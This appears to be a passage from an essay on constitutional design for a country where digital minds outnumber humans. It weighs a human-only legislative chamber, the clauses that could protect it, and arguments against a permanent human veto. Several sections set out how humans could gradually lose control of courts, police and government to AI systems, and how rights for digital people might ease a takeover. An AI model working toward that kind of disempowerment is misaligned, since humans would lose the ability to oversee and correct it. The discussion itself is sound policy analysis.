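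**The meaning of "human" widens.** Bostrom and Shulman hold that an accurate enough computer emulation of a person's brain would be conscious, and that the person could count as having survived in it. A court might reasonably decide that a citizen who moved to a computer was still human. If the emulation then made copies, each could claim the same status, and emulations might eventually fill the chamber. Courts have widened legal categories before. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) notes that American courts have extended the rights of corporations, though it treats the vote as a right the law should withhold from corporations.

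Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal standing (Alexander and Caviola, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Under an Ohio bill, no AI system "shall be considered to possess consciousness" (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Such laws would be weak protection for a chamber reserved for humans, because a later majority could repeal them and it is unclear whether an emulated person would count as an AI system.

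The human chamber can veto bills, but it could lose power if decisions move to regulations, court rulings, international agreements or contracts between large companies, where it may have no say. If the lower house controlled the government, it could pass a few broad laws while humans still trusted it and leave the rest to officials. Congress has lost control of some decisions to US presidents in this way.

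**Refusals come to seem illegitimate.** Members of a chamber that represents 1 per cent of the population would find it embarrassing to reject the majority's bills year after year, and might stop doing so. Some human voters might also want them to give way. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind. The median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 per cent would support further civil rights. About 50 experts answered, and their forecasts varied widely, so the figures show only that many experts expect human opinion to be divided.

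### What better clauses would cost

A more careful charter could block each of these routes, at a price.

| How the house could lose power | Clause that would answer it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Veto becomes a delay | Put the veto itself in the charter | The majority could never pass a law that the house refused, however just |
| Override shortens the delay | Bar the override from changing the charter or itself, and require a referendum of human voters for any change, on the model of New South Wales | Mistakes in the original rules would be hard to correct |
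| Others choose or influence the members | Fix the number of members, let only humans elect them, and give the house its own money and staff | Members who refused digital advice would understand less than the lower house |
| "Human" widens | Define a human as someone with a living human body | People who moved to a computer would lose their political rights in the house |
| Decisions move elsewhere | Require the house's consent on listed subjects, whichever body decides | Government would be slower, and members could not read everything |
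| Refusals seem illegitimate | Limit the veto to a few matters vital to humans | Threats that nobody foresaw would fall outside the list |

The clauses also conflict. A veto over everything leaves no gaps but would be the hardest to defend in public, and limiting it to a short list makes it easier to get round.

Extending the veto to decisions outside the legislature might fail because there would be too many to review. If each of the 100 members worked 2,000 hours a year, the house would have 200,000 hours in total. A government run at digital speed could easily issue a million regulations a year, which would leave 12 minutes of one member's time for each. The house would then need digital staff to decide which regulations mattered, and those staff would hold much of its power.

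Defining a human is also difficult. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, finds that American state legislators use genetics as the test of legal personhood, but objects that this test cannot explain why corporations are legal persons. The objection matters less for a chamber, whose charter only has to settle who may vote and sit. But a genetic test would not stop someone from producing human voters in bulk if technology made that possible. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes from garden debris, and think any society would then restrict reproduction. A human chamber might therefore need limits on producing humans as well as on copying digital minds.

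### The case against a permanent human veto

The better these clauses worked, the more harm they could do to digital minds with just claims. Shulman and Bostrom think that economic pressure could lead companies to frequently erase digital workers and run newer ones on the same hardware. Suppose the lower house votes 495 to 5 to ban erasing workers without their consent. The human house rejects the bill because many of its voters live on income from those companies, just as many of the peers who rejected the 1909 budget owned the land it would have taxed. If the veto is absolute and permanent, the digital minds have no lawful way to stop the erasures, however many elections they win.

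*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar complaint on behalf of Emma, an imaginary AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Emma must live under laws and economic rules but has no vote or other say in them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give a fuller argument for political rights in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. In their view, an AI system could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything, although no current system has both. Such a system would be a free and equal person with a claim to take part in politics. They reject ranking persons by how much they feel, because that would create a caste system. A chamber that only humans may enter ranks persons by origin, so the same objection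 seems to apply to it.

The ease of copying is a good reason to limit the votes of copies, but it does not answer this objection, because a human veto would also bind a digital mind that had never copied itself and never meant to. Shulman and Bostrom propose to test any arrangement by asking whether people would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. A rule that clones must share a vote would probably pass. But few people would accept giving the descendants of a country's first settlers a permanent veto over all legislation on the grounds that later arrivals had larger families.

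The best argument for a chamber reserved for humans is that humans would be unusually vulnerable. If the state paid everyone the same basic income, a digital majority could set it at a level that kept digital minds running but left humans to starve. A minority can reasonably ask for a veto over laws that threaten its survival, even if the majority are full persons. That would justify human control over a short list of matters, such as the food supply, physical safety, a minimum share of wealth and the charter itself, but not a human veto over laws on erasing digital workers. Digital minds could fairly ask for a similar veto over laws that threatened their own survival.

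Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also allow that humans and artificial persons might be treated differently. They doubt anyone can say how many votes to give a system that can split into copies and merge again. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples with agreed relations between them. Separate constitutions would let humans govern themselves without a veto over artificial persons, but the two peoples would still have to divide land, energy and computing power.

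A broad human veto is easier to defend while nobody knows whether any digital minds are persons, because power given to them may be impossible to take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports some rights for digital people, such as holding property and making contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The case for a broad veto would weaken as evidence grew that digital minds were persons.

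Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, which counts against a clause that nobody can amend. The charter could instead require a review every 20 years, but if only humans voted, they would be judging their own privilege, and if everyone voted, the digital majority could end the protection whenever it wished.

### Who would enforce the charter?

Even a fair, carefully written charter would need judges to apply it and officials to obey the judges. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how humans could lose control of both judges and officials without any sudden seizure of power.

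"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that elections are only part of the reason states serve their citizens. States also need people to pay taxes, fight in the army and staff the administration, and those people can refuse. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the police, governments would have much less reason to listen to humans. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

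Suppose the lower house in the imaginary country declares a bill law despite the human house's veto. Humans could go to court, but the judges might be digital or depend on digital clerks. Even if the judges ruled for the human house, the police would still have to enforce the ruling. Humans would no longer pay taxes or hold jobs, so they could not threaten to withhold taxes or strike. The South African government obeyed its judges when they struck down its voting law in 1952, but it depended on people who could have resisted.

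Payments to humans would not solve the problem and could make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state hands out the wealth that AI systems produce, it gains economic leverage over the people who receive it. An upper house that had given up its veto in return for welfare payments would have no way to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries without limits may become more powerful. A human veto is a limit of this kind. Kulveit and colleagues also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

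They reason from incentives and don't estimate how fast the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, humans would keep their jobs and bargaining power for longer. But a country where digital minds outnumber humans 99 to 1 would already have had a great deal of progress, so the worry about enforcement is hard to dismiss in the case where humans would want their own chamber.

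Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way to preserve the arrangement that does not rely on human strength: creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep it and will pass that wish on to later generations. The later paper adds "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce a constitution or the rights of minorities. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one side cannot detect flaws that the other has hidden. The less capable side could instead design the bot and let the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if the designers cannot make it good enough. Humans would probably be the less capable side in both cases.

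*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman rely too much on ideas like rights and consent, which developed among creatures that evolved to dislike servitude. People who build a mind also choose what it will want, so the important question is which motives they give it. The comment favours the 0.01 per cent deal but argues that there is no known way to make it and be sure it will hold.

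It might also be wrong to build minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to produce particular loyalties. They reply that the creators of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, and that a mild wish to respect humans need not conflict with its other aims. In a later paper, they concede that engineered consent does not reliably protect the minds that give it. If digital minds could revise their support for the human chamber, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but humans would be less secure.
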